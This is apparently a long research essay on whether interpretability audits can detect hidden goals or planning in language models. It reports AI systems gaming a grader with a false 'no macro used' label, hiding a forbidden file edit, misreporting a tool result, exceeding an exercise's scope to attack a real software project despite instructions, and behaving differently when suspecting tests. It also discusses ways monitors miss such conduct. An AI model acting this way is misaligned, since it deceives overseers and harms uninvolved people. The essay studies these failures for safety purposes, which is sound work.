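Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). Human auditors can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic later built AI agents to replace them. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools succeeded in 13% of runs, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so it might do worse on a new one.

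Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that access to the training data was crucial in this earlier work. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained without them. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for the incriminating documents, which would be little help in finding an objective that no document describes.

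In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the auditing game with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into English. They trained the autoencoders on generic text and gave the auditing agent no access to the target model's training data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to do something odd, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found autoencoder text describing it as a known bias of reward models.

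Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. These figures aren't comparable with the 13% from 2025, because the auditor was a different model with different tools.

One objection is that the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, could have recognised chocolate in a recipe and supplied the rest from memory. It started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had the Oxford study in its own weights. But when the team used activations from a later layer, the descriptions often named individual preferences without mentioning reward models. If the verbalizer had only been guessing, it should have made the same guess at both layers.

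To win, an auditor had to show that the model knew its odd behaviours as documented preferences of reward models. That finding helps an auditor by linking dozens of oddities to one source, but a model can know why it has a habit without acting in order to score well. The descriptions also didn't significantly increase the number of individual oddities auditors found.

### Insecure code and a toxic persona

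In the other case, nobody intended the broad misconduct. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an example of emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced this at OpenAI and got a stronger effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

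The team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They compared the original model with the retrained ones on the same 44 questions and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misconduct while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

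The strongest of the ten features, called the "toxic persona" feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it made the model misbehave in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the retrained models away from it reduced their misconduct. The rise in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although those models still passed the tests for misconduct.

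Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns many characters from its original training text. When the model is trained further on examples of bad advice, a character who gives bad advice makes those examples more likely. The training therefore strengthens that character, and the model adopts the rest of its behaviour too. Some reasoning models that the team rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

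The toxic persona feature doesn't explain all of the misconduct, however. Several of the other nine features involve sarcasm or satire. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while a satire feature caused factual errors. Each set of training examples produced a different mixture of misconduct, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures.

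The team could also undo most of the change. After training on 120 examples of secure code, the model that had learned to write insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers. The same number of examples of good health advice worked nearly as well. But after longer training, the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The narrow habit can therefore partly survive when the broader misconduct has almost gone, as we might expect if the original training had produced both.

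Fast recovery may be partly due to differences in reply length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model, but traced most of this effect to such differences. After correcting for length, the researchers could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

### How much a few components explain

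Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, measured how much of the misconduct depends on particular attention heads. They trained three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how strongly each pushed activations from the average for good replies towards the average for bad ones, then replaced the output of the top five with what the original model would have produced.

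| Training examples | Misaligned replies | With the five heads restored | With random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Restoring five heads removed about three quarters of the misconduct in the financial and sports models and two fifths in the medical one. Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. Haseeb and Tahir also copied these three heads' outputs from one model to another and measured the effect on the receiving model's preference between prepared good and bad replies. On average, the copied outputs had between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own.

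So models trained on different subjects seem to share some internal mechanisms. But these results come from only nine prompts, and all three training sets consist of advice. Haseeb and Tahir also warn that the direction they used to choose the heads may partly reflect the content or style of the replies.

### Misconduct that depends on the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general cause. They measured how close each of 822 questions was to the bad training examples, using the model's activations before retraining. The closer a question was, the more evil the retrained model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a closer question always got a more evil answer.

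The format of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues changed the format but kept the content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice. These changes roughly halved the misconduct on average.

Earlier work reported that models trained on different bad examples develop nearly the same "misalignment direction", with most cosine similarities above 0.8 (1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated). In the open model Olmo, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. When they removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, it misbehaved more.

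This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to remove misalignment by deleting one direction. The evidence against the persona explanation is weaker. Li and colleagues found no relation between distance and evil in models prompted to act evil, and they conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona. But a persona could also be stronger in situations like those that created it, much as values are in shard theory. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o was active after training on both code and advice, so the disagreement may partly come from differences in the models and in how each team looked for a direction.

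### A character or a goal

Even if the persona explanation is right and a single feature turns a helpful assistant into a villain, the model may not be planning anything. Its advice to rob a bank may just be what such characters say, with no prediction of what the user will do or whether anyone will get hurt. Changing many behaviours at once by steering the feature doesn't show that the model has an aim, because steering a style, such as a pirate accent, would also do that.

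On the other hand, a character can have aims. To write a convincing schemer, a model has to work out what would serve the schemer's aims, and if it has tools, it can carry out the scheme. The evil persona that Gilg and colleagues gave to Gemma changed how the model rated tasks as well as how it spoke. If the office agent edits the shutdown script because rogue AIs in stories do that, it might stop there, or it might also work out how a clever rogue AI would hide the edit.

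An experiment could separate these possibilities by making bad advice lead to a good result. Suppose a user says, believably, that they always do the opposite of what the model recommends, and asks whether to see a doctor about chest pain:

| What the model has learned | Advice to an ordinary user | Advice to a user who does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| To harm the user, by predicting what they will do | Stay at home | See a doctor |
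| To give bad advice, as a habit or a style | Stay at home | Stay at home |

The model might know this trick from stories, so it would have to pass the test on many subjects and with many unfamiliar links between advice and result, as with the two zones. Researchers could then steer the toxic persona feature and see whether the model's advice to both users changed as they would expect if its aim had changed.

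### Objectives that nobody planted

Interpretability may also work better in these studies than it would on an objective that arose by accident. The invented Oxford study gave the hidden objective a name and a written description, which a tool could find in the training data or in the model's memory of it. Anthropic calls the auditing game "a toy model of misalignment". Wang and colleagues also concede that they already knew what misconduct to look for, could easily produce it, and could compare the model with a copy saved just before a short period of training.

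*AuditBench* shows how much audit results depend on the way researchers train a behaviour into a model. It contains 56 models, most of which are hard to get to confess, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% of the time on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training.

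Tools that read or change activations raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points on average, partly because agents followed misleading clues. The best tools overall had another AI write a wide variety of prompts for the model, without looking inside it. Sheshadri and colleagues add that training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a network, so behaviours that develop more diffusely may be harder to find.

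A model that doesn't hide its objective is easier to detect. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide that objective. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and didn't wrongly accuse either of two harmless models.

The usual defence of planted objectives is that nobody can score an audit without knowing the right answer. Emergent misalignment also partly answers the objection to them, since the researchers chose the insecure code but not the malicious character that resulted from training on it. Wang and colleagues later repeated the first step of their search using only the training examples, without the questions that reveal misconduct. The features for the toxic persona and three sarcastic ones were still among the 100 whose activity had risen most.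 But to learn which of the 100 affected the model's conduct, they would still have needed to know what misconduct to test for.

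## Frontier models: what inspection has shown and whether it can rule planning out

Anthropic also inspects its new models for misbehaviour that nobody planted. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers noticed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

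The same instructions said that users couldn't see the tool's output, so the model might have been hiding a discrepancy that nobody would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the case with their natural language autoencoders, whose English descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before calling the tool and returned to that number when it answered. The descriptions referred to deception at the token with the misreported answer, but not before it. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

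They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model was still reading the problem, and it outcompeted a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. This is good evidence that the model had an answer early, but weaker evidence that it had no plan, because the verbalizer could have missed one.

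Another oddity was that early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. The language appeared in the descriptions long before the model wrote in it, and often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They later found such examples, a check that didn't involve activations. The model had apparently learned to guess a user's native language and reply in it, which doesn't require a plan.

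### Unspoken thoughts about a grader

Anthropic found a more worrying example in Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and wrote "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The verbalizer described this line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output didn't mention a grader or any attempt to mislead one.

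The line's only obvious use is its effect on whoever checks the script, so planning is a natural explanation. But if training rewarded reassuring labels often enough, the model could have added this one without predicting anyone's reaction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a causal test on a simpler case in Opus 4.6. A user asked for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt gave a reward of 0.2 for even numbers and nothing for odd ones. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without that line, but almost always gave an even one when it was included, and never mentioned the reward.

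The researchers took descriptions of the activations at the token that ends the reward code and changed "reward" to "penalty". As in the carrot poem, they turned this edit into a steering direction, which they added only at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random direction. This is better evidence than the rabbit-to-mouse edit, because changing "reward" to "penalty" didn't introduce the answer the researchers were looking for.

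So Opus 4.6's representation of the reward affects its choice. A system that predicts its reward would respond to this edit, but so would one that has learned to do whatever the prompt marks as rewarded. Small changes to the prompt also alter the model's behaviour, and the team couldn't reproduce the result through Anthropic's public service. The result doesn't establish why Mythos Preview wrote its misleading line.

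Another case resembles the office agent hiding its edit. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Mythos Preview gave itself permission to edit a file it shouldn't have been able to change, then removed the evidence and described this as tidying up. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer's output included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". The agreement between the two tools makes it more likely that this information was present in the model. But the readings would be the same if the model merely recognised its action as a cover-up and had not planned it. To test whether the representation caused the cover-up, researchers would need to change it and see whether the cover-up stopped. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that nearly all the severe incidents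 involved earlier internal versions of the model.

### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer called Kyle is about to have it replaced and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 didn't, and its reasoning in one transcript expressed no suspicion that it was being tested. However, the verbalizer's description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

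Because nobody can check directly whether the model believed this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make it more or less suspicious and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as suspicious if any token's description clearly referred to a test.

First, they compared tests with ordinary use. Of 50 internal coding conversations, 2 counted as suspicious, and both were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced suspicion. Next, they steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the measured suspicion rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. Suspicion fell or stayed the same on every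 one, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results are good evidence that the tool detects unspoken suspicion, but they don't measure how strong the suspicion is. The tool can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 said it suspected a test more often than the tool's descriptions indicated suspicion. Even tokens right next to the stated suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it.

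A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one. Anthropic's more recent audits therefore score whether suspicion is connected to a choice the model makes. Suspicion shaped a substantial choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these figures don't show whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

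### An attack on a real project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

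In the worst run, the model failed to solve the exercise by permitted means and then attacked a real software project whose maintainer wasn't involved in the test. The attack didn't succeed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. AISI's researchers didn't know at first how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

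Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took one such summary from just before a key step in the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with another AI simulating its tools' responses so that nothing reached the outside world.

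Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with all 16 additions, as often as it had with none. Yet with only about four additions, when the researchers asked it separately, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

### What the model may have been doing

Suppose Mythos 5 was a planner. Its choice would then depend on something like this:

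value of attacking = *P*(success) × *V*(task) − *P*(real) × *H*

Here *V*(task) is how much the model values finishing the task, *P*(real) is the probability it assigns to the maintainer being a real person, and *H* is how much it minds harming a real person. With a 20% chance of success and a task worth 10, the first term is 2. If *H* is only 1, the model will attack even when it is certain the person is real. If *H* is 20, it will attack only when it puts that probability below 10%. The model plans in both cases, but it attacks in the first because it gives little weight to harm and in the second because it doesn't believe there is anyone to harm. A model with a habit of pushing on with tasks might attack without making any such calculation.

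The first reading fits the gap between the model's answers and its conduct. It also fits a second experiment, in which Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack on an outside party in 60% of runs. When it stopped short of that, it mainly gave practical obstacles as the reason, as we would expect if it cared about the chance of success and very little about harm. But a model's explanation of its own behavior can be far from the actual mechanism, as Haiku's account of how it adds shows.

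The habit reading has a precedent in the grid agent, whose activations often contained a better move than the one it made. In the replays of the July attack, models explicitly considered harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they continued attacking, depending on the model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models were less likely to attack if they recognised harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. However, a single fixed response does not easily explain a long effort to get around unfamiliar obstacles. The model may have planned how to reach its target while a habit of finishing tasks determined whether it pursued the target at all.

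Mythos 5 often called the maintainer simulated, but its reasons were poor. In about 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 such invalid arguments, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion helped them finish the task.

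In the 25 runs with all 16 additions, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn, and it answered "simulated" more often as the task went on. The belief it reported at the start may not have been the one it acted on later, which makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that it acted as it did because it didn't think the maintainer was real. So the gap between its answers and its conduct doesn't prove that it knowingly chose to harm someone.

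Motivated reasoning also makes the first two readings harder to tell apart. In the equation, *P*(real) should depend only on the evidence. If the model lowers it because doing so favors finishing the task, its values are affecting its predictions, and a planner should keep the two separate. A developer who raised *H* might get a model that is more biased toward concluding that nobody is there.

AISI's evidence consists of what the models wrote and did. Anthropic has published some evidence about Mythos 5's internals, but it predates the incident. The model's system card reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware that these actions were "transgressive" as it took them. This counts against disbelief as a general explanation of the model's recklessness, but it doesn't show what the model represented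 about this maintainer. It also doesn't show that the awareness had any effect, since jailbroken models also represent a request as harmful while they help with it. Researchers could learn more by strengthening the model's representation that the maintainer is real at the moment it acts. If the attacks stopped, disbelief would be the better explanation.

The problem extends beyond one model or company. In the 100 simulated exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver an attack in 32% of runs, though it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated. Claude models released after Mythos 5 did so in at most 1% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement. AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2%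 of its runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Researchers could investigate this directly by steering a newer model away from suspecting a test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, and then counting the attacks.

### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

Each of these inspections started with something odd that a model had done. To be confident that a model never plans against the values they intended, developers would also need to know about plans it hasn't acted on, including plans that no test has triggered. Finding one well-tested planning mechanism is enough to prove that a network plans, but failing to find one proves little unless the search covered nearly everything.

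Coverage is poor even within a single response. Suppose a response is 5,000 tokens long and a relevant thought is readable at 20 of them. An auditor who samples 50 tokens at random has about an 18% chance of hitting any of the 20. Reading every token would help, but the verbalizer uses around 500 tokens to describe each activation, or 2.5 million for this response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens as impractical to read in full, and an agent on a long task can easily produce a longer one.

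The descriptions are also incomplete, accounting for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. That percentage is not the chance of finding a plan, because a small component can have a large effect on behaviour. Gemma's preference vector, which could move a choice from 1% to 99%, is one direction among 5,376. If the variance were spread evenly over them, each would hold about 0.02%, and a description could account for 80% of the total while missing more than a thousand directions. The missing variance might not affect anything important, but we can't tell from the percentage alone.

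A model may also contain information that it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted during training. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other tools can detect it.

Even a perfect description of every activation would leave out how the activations affect one another. Descriptions can also miss relevant activity. The Sokoban network is millions of times smaller than the largest language models, yet the first search for how it evaluates its plans missed activity in the path channels that does part of the evaluation.

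It is easier to rule out planning behind a particular decision. If researchers could show that the early answer of 491 fully accounted for what Opus 4.6 reported, there would be no need to assume a plan to deceive. To show this, they would have to rebuild the decision from the parts they had identified and match the model's answers across many variations of the problem. This still wouldn't rule out planning behind the model's other decisions.

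### How much assurance to expect

In his 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability, Amodei called for something like a brain scan for AI that would likely reveal flaws, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He bet strongly that this would be possible within five to ten years, and said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

With that year about to begin, the tools have found real problems, but they aren't reliable in this sense. In the auditing game, agents with the new autoencoders identified the planted objective in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had no access to the training data. To see how little a failed search would then mean, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has such an objective, and that an audit finds it 15% of the time if it exists and never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the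 chance is still 8.6%:

0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 0.086

An audit that succeeded 90% of the time would reduce it to 1.1%. Repeating the weak audit would help only if the attempts failed for different reasons.

Anthropic relies on more than interpretability to argue that its models are not seriously misaligned. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, rates "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" as very unlikely on four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the particular way the company trained these models, and its alignment assessment. Each ground alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they could fail independently, but a model that recognises tests could undermine more than one. The report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

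In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argued that highly reliable detection of deception is out of reach for now, because researchers can't be sure their tools haven't missed something and have few confirmed examples of deception to test them on. Behavioural tests aren't highly reliable either, because a capable deceiver could pass them. Nanda still supports using interpretability as one of several layers of protection, to explain strange behaviour, and to make other tests harder to fool. In a later essay, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommended choosing problems where researchers can measure whether a method helps, and trying simple methods first.

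The cases from Anthropic's audits fit these modest aims. Tracing the Russian replies to faulty training data was useful whether or not anyone could list everything else inside Opus 4.6. But adding layers of protection helps much only if the layers miss different problems. Two checks that each miss 20% of problems together miss 4% if their failures are independent, and 20% if they miss the same ones.

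Motivated reasoning could cause shared failures of this kind. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged a similar incident, because the model's written reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Inspecting the model's internals might show that it represented its target as real. But if motivated reasoning had led it to represent the target as simulated, a lie detector would find nothing either, and an auditor would have to look for the bias that produced the belief.

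Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the more ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that full understanding is still worth pursuing and citing progress in finding circuits that are both simple and faithful to what the network does. The neuron findings of 2026 have strengthened his case, because a network made mostly of legible parts should be easier to explain in full. But the number of neurons behind each token grows with the size of the model, and nobody has yet assembled the parts of a frontier model into an account of its decisions. I'd weigh the two positions differently for different purposes.

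Nanda's approach already works for fixing a known fault, but certifying that a model has no hidden plans would need something close to what Gao hopes for.

### Changing the target of a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, suggested using interpretability to find the part of a model that searches for plans, then changing what it searches for. This wouldn't require understanding the whole model.

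The proposal assumes that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the model. Such a process should accept many targets, because a planner has to solve many smaller problems on the way to a large one. To finish its files, the office agent might first need to search for a way to free disk space and then for someone who can grant a permission. The proposal also assumes that the model represents human concepts, such as what its user intends, in a form that researchers can identify. They would then connect the chosen concept to the search as its permanent target.

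If this worked, a planner would be easier to correct than a collection of habits. One edit would redirect its behaviour wherever it uses the search and leave its abilities intact. Developers wouldn't have to find each harmful plan in advance.

The small networks offer only partial precedents. Researchers have redirected the mouse in the maze, but nobody has shown that its network searches. The Sokoban network builds and revises routes, but it has no known place where an experimenter could write "avoid the mud". Leela's general search is ordinary code outside the network, and programmers can already change what it looks for.

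Language models may also do much of their searching in writing, with a target that comes from the prompt. If so, changing the instructions would change the target. But Mythos 5 sometimes continued its attack despite an explicit instruction not to. Either something besides the written target was also guiding it, or the model found a way to read the instruction as not applying.

The concept that researchers connect to the search would have to be accurate too. If the model's concept of what a user intends is closer to "what the user would approve of", a capable planner might pursue approval by hiding its mistakes. Changing the search's target could also fail to change habits that bypass the search, like the late preference for safe moves that overrides Leela's look-ahead. To be confident that the edit had changed all of the model's planning, its developers would have to know that the network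 had no second search process, which is another claim that something is absent.
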